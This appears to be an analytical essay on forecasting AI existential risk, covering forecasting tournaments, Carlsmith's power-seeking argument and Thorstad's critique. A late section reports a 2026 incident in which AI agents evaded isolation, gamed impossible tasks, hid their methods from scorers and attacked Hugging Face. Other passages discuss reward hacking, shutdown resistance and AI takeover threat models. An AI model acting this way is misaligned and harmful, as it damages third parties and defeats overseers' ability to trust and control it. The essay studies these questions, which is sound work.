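If everyone's evidence is noisy but unbiased, a forecaster expects the others to be right on average. Both terms then equal her own best estimate, so she reports it honestly.

Suppose she puts the chance of extinction at 3% but expects the other group to say 0.4%. If the prize matters nine times as much to her as the truth, she will report 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 0.4% = 0.66%. Most of her disagreement will then be missing from the record, whether or not she was right. The problem is worse if everyone unknowingly shares the same mistake, because nobody moves her answer toward the other group's, the two groups agree closely, and they all earn high scores for a wrong estimate.

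Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another. They also worry that one team may have private information, such as an article in a language few people read, and suggest large teams to reduce this risk. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. But adding people does not help much against a mistake that they all make. Strong records on elections also don't show that a group is unbiased about AI.

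The best evidence for the method comes from an experiment in June 2021. The researchers asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, less than four weeks ahead. They told one group that its forecasts would be scored against the real outcomes, another that its forecasts would be scored against those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that prizes would be random. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. On a measure that used each person's whole range of estimates, scoring against real outcomes worked somewhat better. So people try harder when they must match a well-informed panel. But the panel could learn a great deal about oil prices four weeks ahead, and nobody has shown that a panel can learn as much about AI in 2100.

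In the tournament, participants gave their own estimates separately from their predictions of other people's, so they had less reason to distort their own. Among the fifth of participants who best predicted others' estimates, the median probability given for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, well below the medians for the full groups. But only five experts were in that top fifth, and skill at predicting others' estimates does not obviously help in judging extinction risk. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters did better only at predicting other superforecasters, and suggests that this may be because they are a small social group who often discuss forecasts together.

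The method will probably work less well a second time. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the 2022 medians are now public, so a participant who wants a good score can copy them.

### What the first answers showed

By mid-2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions, and in September it published a study of how everyone had done. Four of the outcomes concerned AI performance. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU a broad multiple-choice exam and QuALITY a test of reading long passages. AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Here are the probabilities that the two groups had given to results that then occurred:

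| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, where lower is better. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

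How strongly this favours the experts depends on how independent the four results are. If they were fully independent, we could multiply the probabilities, and the experts' forecasts would fit what happened about 65 times better. But language models generally improved faster than expected, and that one surprise probably explains most of each result. If we count it once, using the averages, the experts' forecasts fit about 2.5 times better. The true figure is probably closer to 2.5.

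Superforecasters did better than experts on climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. AI experts also expected more technological change than superforecasters did, and in their field this was closer to the truth. Their better result may therefore come partly from general optimism about technology as well as from knowledge of AI.

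Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

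For extinction, the no-change rule would say that the risk is zero. It would go on scoring perfectly until the year it failed.

### What the missing correlation can show

The institute also checked whether people who did better on the 38 questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

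This counts against both the claim that clear-headed forecasters recognize that worry about AI is unfounded and the claim that the people who worry are those who understand what is coming. If either were strongly true of these participants, some sign of it should have appeared.

A weaker correlation could still exist. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. The accuracy scores are also noisy, because they rest on 38 questions, some of which had related outcomes, and noise pulls a measured correlation towards zero. If a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill and the rest were luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.15, which this sample could barely detect. Among the 30 or so AI experts, even a measured correlation of 0.35 could be due to chance.

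Given the null result, we can't use this kind of score to tell whether 0.38% or 3% is the better estimate, though one may still be better than the other. A clear correlation would also have been hard to interpret, because someone would have needed to show that skill at forecasting over three years carries over to forecasts for 2100.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that no forecaster's record could show a tendency to exaggerate rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who does too but never gives a forecast below 1%. The two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster has the better Brier score, we would need about a trillion forecasts.

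The number of forecasts needed depends heavily on the set-up. Roughly 80,000 are enough if both people answer the same questions, because most of the luck cancels out, and about 800 are enough if every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%. A tournament with 800 forecasts would be large but possible, so researchers could find out who exaggerates rare risks in general. They would then have to argue that someone who overestimates the chance of, say, a dam failure or a coup also overestimates the chance of extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill transfers between such different subjects, and this is a much stronger objection than the one about sample size.

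### Being wrong about speed

The four AI results suggest an argument for the experts' estimates of AI risk. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did, so perhaps they underestimated the danger for the same reason.

A survey after the tournament allows a rough check. Participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. In the survey, AGI meant cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the world as profoundly.

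| Median estimate, survey respondents only | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The assumption raised the superforecasters' estimate more than fourfold, so expectations about speed mattered to them. But the experts' estimate also rose, and was still six times as high. On these figures, a superforecaster who accepted being wrong about speed would move to about 1%, not to the experts' 6%. The comparison is imperfect because AGI in 2030 would leave much more time for things to go wrong before 2100 than AGI in 2069 would. The last row suggests that time matters to superforecasters in particular.

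Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that some of the higher estimates reflect people's tendency to look for evidence that confirms their beliefs. They think people do this more freely when no result will soon show whether they were right. Participants who were most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

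The overestimate is an error, because the tournament recorded what other people thought. The difference between short and long horizons is harder to interpret. Someone who honestly believes that AI will be safe until it becomes much more capable than people, and then very dangerous, should also give ordinary short-run forecasts and extreme long-run ones. Long-run forecasts that the world will carry on as usual are just as hard to check as the extreme ones.

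### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI and asked them to work out why. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other 11 were "concerned" experts, whom staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community had recommended. The question was about existential catastrophe, which meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

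The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the start, the sceptics' median estimate of AI risk by 2100 was 0.10% and the concerned group's was 25%. Eight weeks later, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so for a reason unrelated to the sceptics, which was that politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

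Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement. The institute had hoped to trace it to "cruxes", meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer would be expected to narrow a typical gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or roughly 5%.

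No single question could do much better, because a consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. In one of the institute's examples, a concerned participant at 25% gives a crux a 20% chance of happening. Her estimate will fall to 6.2% if it happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. Since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25, she expects no change on average. Two people can therefore expect the gap between them to shrink only if they disagree about how likely the crux is. In the tournament, the most and least worried participants gave surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-run indicators, so they mostly agreed about the 2020s despite drawing different conclusions about the 2090s.

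The METR question was an exception. According to Karger, the sceptics gave a positive finding only about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. For another study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters and collected 75 questions that might change people's views on AI risk, so there may be better cruxes than those the 22 participants found.

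The two sides agreed much more about the risk over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad in that time. The sceptics also gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI able to outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking would exist by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

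Part of this agreement comes from the wider list of bad outcomes. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, roughly 19 times their 0.12% estimate for existential catastrophe. They must think either that most of the danger comes later or that most of the bad outcomes are less severe than extinction or permanent collapse. Agreement on a thousand-year forecast isn't evidence that the forecast is accurate, and many participants said they had little confidence in forecasts of such distant events.

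The remaining difference was one of outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, and no forecasting record yet shows whether that distrust was justified.

### Forecasts made since the tournament

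The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts alongside superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which it published in June 2026, reports a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. To count as AGI, AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

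The superforecasters now expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts do. In 2022 they were more doubtful than the experts about AI progress, though the earlier questions used different definitions and different people answered them. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so both groups may still expect AGI too late.

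Other forecasters have erred in the opposite direction. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027. In this month-by-month scenario, AI systems take over AI research and far surpass people by the end of 2027. They kill almost everyone in 2030 in one of its two endings. Early in 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025. It estimated that progress on the measurable ones was roughly two-thirds as fast as predicted, and judged most of the others about on schedule.

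If progress continued at two-thirds of the scenario's speed, the events it places at the end of 2027 would happen in about the middle of 2029. One year is a short period to extrapolate from, and the project was assessing its own predictions. Still, it made claims precise enough to be proved wrong, which few earlier futurists did, and it reported that progress had been slower than in its scenario.

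On this evidence, AI has advanced faster than the tournament's participants expected and somewhat slower than AI 2027 described. Neither result bears directly on the scenario's most important claim, that AI systems as capable as those it describes would turn against people, and none of the scenario's predictions for 2025 tested that claim.

### What 2030 could settle

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would favor the experts' forecast by a factor of nine, while a no would favor the superforecasters' by a factor of only 1.09. Other questions cover spending on computing research, the share of people in work or looking for it, and the size of the software industry, so they test whether AI is changing the economy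 as well as passing exams. Most of the 2023 project's questions will also have resolved by then.

By then the institute will have scored the same people's forecasts at two horizons, about three years and about eight. It can check whether those who did well on the first set also did well on the second, and whether the more accurate medium-run forecasters are more or less worried about AI. If the three-year scores don't predict the eight-year ones, it will be very hard to argue that they are any guide to the accuracy of forecasts for 2100. Even if they do, the forecasters' accuracy over the remaining seventy years will be untested.

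Researchers can get more evidence on how fast AI is advancing before then. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away and a running record of which forecasters are accurate. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that better forecasts would save a great many lives in expectation, even if only forecasts one to five years ahead improved. A government deciding what to require of AI developers next year could use such forecasts without knowing who is right about 2100.

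The extinction forecasts will hardly be tested. If AI hasn't caused extinction by the end of 2030, that will favour the superforecasters' estimate of 0.0001% over the experts' 0.02% by a factor of only 1.0002. Using the two groups' estimates for later dates, the factor would be 1.01 for survival until 2050 and 1.03 for survival until 2100. Someone who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to be right would be about 51% confident in the superforecasters after 78 years without extinction.

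## Whether theoretical arguments can support an estimate of AI risk

We have so little prospect of testing estimates of AI risk that we have to judge them mainly by the reasoning behind them. No AI system has ever taken power from humanity, so there are no past cases to count. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far, as one might with deaths from terrorism, but AI has caused too few to establish a good trend. Such a trend would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current systems, and people are worried about future ones.

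### Six steps to 5%

One alternative is decomposition, which means breaking an event into steps, estimating the probability of each and multiplying. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at something that brings power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They make plans in pursuit of objectives. And their models of the world are accurate enough to represent what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith made six claims about the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the claims above it are true:

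| Claim | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
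| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He gave the third claim only 40% partly because developers may just need a system that behaves well in the situations it meets, rather than in every conceivable one. He also expected testing to reveal many problems in advance. He gave the fifth 40% because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is very far from the loss of all human control.

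In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the individual probabilities could produce such an increase. Raising each of the first five by 15% of its value, for example from 40% to 46%, doubles the overall estimate. Adding ten percentage points to each of the five gives 12%, and subtracting ten gives 1.8%. Yet hardly anyone could explain why they believe 65% rather than 55%. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His best guess moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

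The method is more useful for finding out where people disagree. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project put the risk by 2100 at 0.12%. Someone who accepted the first two probabilities in this chain and the last would have to set the other three at about 13% each to get that answer. So a fortyfold difference in the total can come from three moderate differences, which people can discuss separately.

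### Missing routes and false precision

Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes the estimate too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Cautious people rarely call anything nearly certain, and someone who never goes above 90% can't get more than 53% from six steps or 35% from ten, whatever the facts are. When judging a later claim, people may also fail to fully assume that the earlier ones are true. Suppose two claims each look 40% likely on their own. If they are independent, the chance that both are true is 16%, but if the first being true would make the second 80% likely, the chance is 32%.

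The product also covers only one route to disaster, so Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound. Someone might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system that lacked one of the three properties might still seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives the wrong people power. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute praised the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, but considered 5% "much too low".

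Other critics think a detailed chain makes guesswork look like measurement. Carlsmith partly shared this concern. His scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions usually turn out wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed AI risk with were worried about it.

A single figure for each step can hide how uncertain the total is. Bates carried the uncertainty about each step through the calculation in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. His best estimate was about 1.6%, and he thought it more likely than not that the risk was below 3%. Suppose a chain has five steps, and each is equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%. The arithmetic mean of the possible products is 3.1%, but there is an 81% chance that the product is below 1%. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to high values, is only 0.24%. A reader on the Effective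 Altruism Forum objected to Bates's use of a geometric mean, and Bates agreed that there was a reasonable argument for the arithmetic mean. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the arithmetic mean, because the few dangerous cases contribute most of the expected loss.

Carlsmith also tried a version with only three steps, which gave 65% × 35% × 20%, or about 4.6%. This only weakly confirms the estimate from his longer version, since he had tried to make the two consistent. Some objections imply that his estimate is too high and others that it is too low, and nobody knows which error is larger. His reasoning can support the view that a risk of several percent is not absurd, but it can't establish whether 2% is a better estimate than 10%.

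### Why AI systems might seek power

The third and fourth claims rest largely on an argument called instrumental convergence, which Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed from 2008 onwards. It says that very different objectives give a system reason to pursue the same means:

1. Developers build systems that choose actions by predicting how well they will achieve an objective.
2. Developers can't fully control those objectives, so some systems will have ones that nobody intended.
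3. Almost any objective is easier to achieve with more power, such as money, computers, influence over people and protection against shutdown.
4. A system with an accurate model of the world can work this out, so it will tend to rate plans that gain power highly.
5. Unless its objectives or circumstances count against those plans, it will carry some of them out.
6. People would try to stop a system with the wrong objectives, so it may also have reason to take power away from people.

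Good evidence supports the second step, at least in simple systems. Developers often reward something that only roughly matches what they want. In one boat-racing game, a system that earned rewards for hitting blocks along the course learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Even with a perfect reward, a system trained in mazes where a green arrow always marks the exit may learn to find green arrows instead of exits.

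OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments illustrate the third step. The company rewarded one team of agents for staying hidden and the other for finding them. Both teams learned to take control of blocks and ramps, although neither was directly rewarded for this.

The fifth step is less secure. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that manages an electricity grid and wrongly sends all the power to one town during storms. Its objective is faulty, but it might never consider a plan to gain more control. Developers will penalise any power-seeking they notice in training, which might stop systems from considering such plans. Carlsmith doubts that this would be easy, because the system would have to plan well while consistently ignoring something useful. But he lists this as one of the parts of the argument where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

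### Thorstad's critique

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often conflate. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents will therefore pursue it. The third is that they will pursue so much of it that humanity will permanently lose control if they succeed. He thinks the argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, and that its defenders have mostly supported the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

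Thorstad accepts that developers will build systems with somewhat faulty goals, such as one that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. A system would be catastrophic only if it cared far too little about humanity losing power, or valued something else enough to outweigh it. Thorstad thinks the usual examples don't show that this is likely. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that was asked to cure cancer quickly and gave everyone tumours to test drugs on them. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would do this, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. He concludes that systems trained on vast amounts of human writing are much less likely to make such mistakes than the simple systems in most of the examples.

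Carlsmith had already answered a version of this point. He expects capable systems to understand what people want, but asks whether they will pursue it for its own sake. A confidence trickster, for example, understands honesty but deceives people anyway. GPT-4o's reply is good evidence that it understood the moral problem, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do if it could benefit from breaking a rule.

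Carlsmith also replies to the comparison with people. Most of us don't devote our lives to building a billion-dollar company, but we would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. We seek less power than we might partly because it is hard to get and other people are about as capable as we are. An AI system might be much less limited in these ways. Thorstad could answer that he would not pick up the cheque if cashing it would ruin millions of people. The dispute then depends on whether training gives AI systems scruples that hold when the temptation is large.

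Defenders can also object that Thorstad asks them to prove too much. Carlsmith's argument requires only that some systems seek power, and he considers their combined effect. Humanity could lose control to many competing systems even if none aimed to rule the world. However, if only a few systems misbehave, people can use the others to help stop them, which makes the fifth claim in Carlsmith's chain less likely.

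Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorem in 2021. Suppose an agent can shut itself down or move to any one of nine other states and stay there. If we assign ten different values to the ten states in every possible order, shutdown is best in only a tenth of the cases. The theorem generalises this result to show that an agent does at least as well by keeping more options open under most rearrangements of its rewards.

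Thorstad has three objections. First, an agent could resist shutdown without trying to disempower anyone. "Power" in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and even an agent that wants to save the whales needs that. Second, designers could replace the shutdown state with, say, 100 connected states in which the agent does harmless things like counting sheep. The same counting would then favour the harmless states in 100 cases out of 109. If defenders reply that a sensible agent would see that these states are much the same, they can no longer rely on counting states.

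His third and most damaging objection is that the number of ways to rearrange an agent's values doesn't show how likely training is to produce each arrangement. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would give an equally simple arrangement, but it isn't just luck that he doesn't have those values. This seems right, so the theorem can't supply a probability that real systems will seek power. Defenders can accept that and still argue from how training works, as Carlsmith mostly does. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár have also tried to extend the theorem to trained agents.

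Thorstad claims that the leading arguments don't establish catastrophic power-seeking, which is different from showing that it is very unlikely. Carlsmith never treated the two steps most affected as established, since he gave them probabilities of 40% and 65%. A reader persuaded by Thorstad who halved both probabilities would lower the final estimate from 5.1% to 1.3%. To lower it to one in a million, she would need positive evidence, such as a well-tested account of how training reliably produces good values.

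### Are guesses fit for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

To estimate a risk inductively, people count similar cases. Insurers do this for car accidents, where a different choice of past data might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have tried comparisons with extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

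The deductive way to estimate a risk is to use a theory. In one story, Sherlock Holmes says there is exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect, because he has worked out how the man is searching for a stolen jewel. Estimates of asteroid risk rest partly on physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI technology and its governance will develop.

That leaves expert judgement, which produces what Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Carlsmith's estimate has the form of a deduction, but each number in it is a judgement of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor add that governments owe people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that a guess doesn't provide one. They argue that governments should instead adopt policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development.

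Ben Chugg made a similar complaint about longtermists' probabilities, and the same reply applies. A government that gives no figure still acts as if it had one. Suppose a rule on testing would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. If we count only money, the rule is worth having when the chance of disaster without it is above 0.02%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, or as if the rule wouldn't work. If officials state their figure, other people can challenge it. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus similarly defends using probabilities in policy, partly because they make forecasters accountable.

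The figure doesn't have to be precise if it is clearly on one side of the threshold. A commenter on Marcus's newsletter, who works on modelling AI risk, says such estimates matter only in relation to specific decisions. If someone believes the chance of the disaster is between 1% and 40%, she should support the testing rule, because that whole range is above the threshold. If the rule were worthwhile only above 5%, she couldn't decide from that range alone whether to support it.

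Officials would also need to know whether the rule would halve the risk. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that an overall estimate of AI risk doesn't show what an intervention would achieve. Another notes that Narayanan and Kapoor say restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk. That is also a judgement about probability, and it has the same lack of similar cases and tested theory to support it.

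Their argument about legitimacy is stronger. A government may reasonably demand better evidence before it bans something than before it pays for research, even when a calculation favours both. This limits what a government should do on the basis of a guess, but the government still needs to make one.

### What AI agents did in July 2026

Researchers can also test parts of the theory by watching what AI systems do. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data.

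Many of the agents had unintentionally been given tasks that were impossible to complete properly. They cooperated to find a way to get a passing score anyway, and looked for ways to hide how they had done it. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. Agents joined in despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. At least one refused. A comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes an agent calling the conduct malicious and deciding not to take part.

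METR's investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. The data also omitted a small fraction of the relevant activity.

Even so, the incident is good evidence for several steps of the instrumental-convergence argument. Without being told to, the agents found allies, broke into another company's systems and hid what they were doing, because these steps seemed useful for getting a passing score. This supports the second of Thorstad's three claims, at least for these agents. It also weakens the reassurance he takes from GPT-4o's answer, since agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and carried on.

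It doesn't establish his third claim. As far as METR could tell, the agents were trying to pass a test, a narrow and short-term aim. To predict permanent control over humanity from this, we have to assume that future systems will have longer-lasting aims and much greater abilities, and that people will fail to stop them. Carlsmith expected early incidents to prompt new safeguards, which is one reason he put the chance of catastrophe below 50% even after $1 trillion of damage.

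How far the July incident should change someone's mind depends on what other theories predicted. Suppose she gives a 20% chance to the theory that advanced AI systems will seek lasting power. If that theory made such an incident twice as likely as its rivals did, her confidence should rise to 33%. But under one rival theory, training teaches agents to get high scores by any means available, and they have no use for power once the score is settled. That theory predicts the incident about equally well, so the incident can't help us choose between the two.

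### What to look for next

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants investigators to answer. They include whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Experiments could also separate the theory of lasting power-seeking from its rival:

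| Situation | Would raise confidence in the theory | Would lower it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents have tasks they can complete properly | They still gather access or resources they don't need | They do the task and nothing else |
| The score is final | They try to keep the access they have gained | They give it up |
| Shutdown would not affect the score | They resist it | They accept it |
| Developers train agents not to behave this way | The behaviour returns in new settings | It stays away in new settings |
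| More capable models get the same opportunities | They seek power more often | They seek it less often |

The first three tests bear most directly on what agents are trying to achieve. The fourth bears on Carlsmith's third claim, because a reliable remedy would make it easier to build safe systems. It would also be encouraging if investigators traced the July behaviour to a few training runs and removed it by changing those runs.

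Bad behaviour in these tests would be easier to interpret than good behaviour. Carlsmith points out that a system with long-term aims might behave well for years, until seeking power was worth the risk of getting caught. The agents in July were already trying to mislead a scorer they believed would read their transcripts. Good behaviour therefore counts for more when an agent has no sign that anyone is watching, or when researchers can check its objectives by examining its internal workings. But good behaviour has to count for something, because if defenders of the theory attributed every good result to deception, no experiment could lower their estimate.

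## How far the case for reducing AI risk depends on the distant future

Observing AI agents can help researchers judge how likely a catastrophe is in the next few decades, but not how much people would lose in one. These questions are easy to confuse because expected loss depends on both the probability of a catastrophe and the size of the loss. Only the size can depend on the far future. Someone can believe that AI will probably kill everyone by 2050 without having any view about the year 3000, or expect trillions of people to live after 3000 while thinking that AI is harmless.

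Some estimates of "existential" risk depend partly on judgements about the distant future. Carlsmith counts a loss of power to AI systems only if it is permanent, so his 5% estimate includes a judgement that people would not regain control in, say, 2300. An estimate of the risk of extinction alone doesn't require that judgement.

### What present lives can justify

In *What we owe (to) the present* (2024), published in the futures studies journal *Futures*, the philosophers Björn Lundgren and Karolina Kudlek doubt that the far future makes any difference to what we should do. In *Is the Far Future Irrelevant for Moral Decision-Making?*, a forum user, Tristan D (2024), summarises their examples. People could see that abolishing slavery was right without thinking about the far future, and they can see that preventing an existential catastrophe is urgent in the same way, because people alive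 now and the next few generations are reason enough. If concern for the far future did change what we should do, acting on it would take resources from people who are ill or hungry today.

The benefits to people alive today support the claim that reducing extinction risk is urgent. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so cutting the chance of extinction in the near future by 0.1 percentage points saves about 8 million of them in expectation.

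In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate what reducing the risk of catastrophe is worth to the United States. They propose measures against nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, with at most $10 billion of it for AI. They assume that these measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. Those lives are worth $646 billion at $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, discounted by 7% a year for ten years. Americans alive today would get about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, which alone exceeds the cost.

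The estimate that the measures would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points is the weakest figure. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, but they have no data to support either number. If we count only the benefits to living Americans, the measures are not worth $400 billion if the cut is smaller than about 0.08 points.

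The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion about AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He supposes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in about ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's national income would remove half of the removable part. Even with no concern for future generations, the best policy in this model is to spend 15.8% of income a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.1%, the best policy is to spend nothing. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best share of income to spend averaged 8.1%, but in a third of the simulations it was zero.

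*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a 3% annual discount rate in its main scenario. At that rate, a benefit a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as the same benefit today. The paper still finds that society should give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid the danger, even on estimates of AI risk as low as 1%. Nobody knows how much that spending would reduce the risk, so the study can't determine the right budget, but it weakens the claim that only a longtermist could want a large one.

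### What the far future can change

In the discussion of Tristan D's post, Lundgren clarified that he and Kudlek accept that we can do things that are good for the future. Their claim is only that people can recognise such acts as good without considering the far future. But a donor or a government also has to know how good the acts are, because money spent on AI safety can't be spent on anything else.

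Suppose a donor can save a child's life for $3,000 with vitamin A supplements. If only present people count, cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points is better value if it costs less than about $25 billion. If 100 trillion people are still to come, as Greaves and colleagues assume, it is better value up to $300 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year. Benjamin Todd estimates that $100 billion could cut the risk by one percentage point. That is about $1,200 per present life saved, so a donor who accepts his estimate would favour reducing the risk even without counting future people. Shulman and Thornley's measures would cost up to $80,000 per life saved worldwide, which is far less than the US government is willing to pay to save a life but far more than the donor's $3,000.

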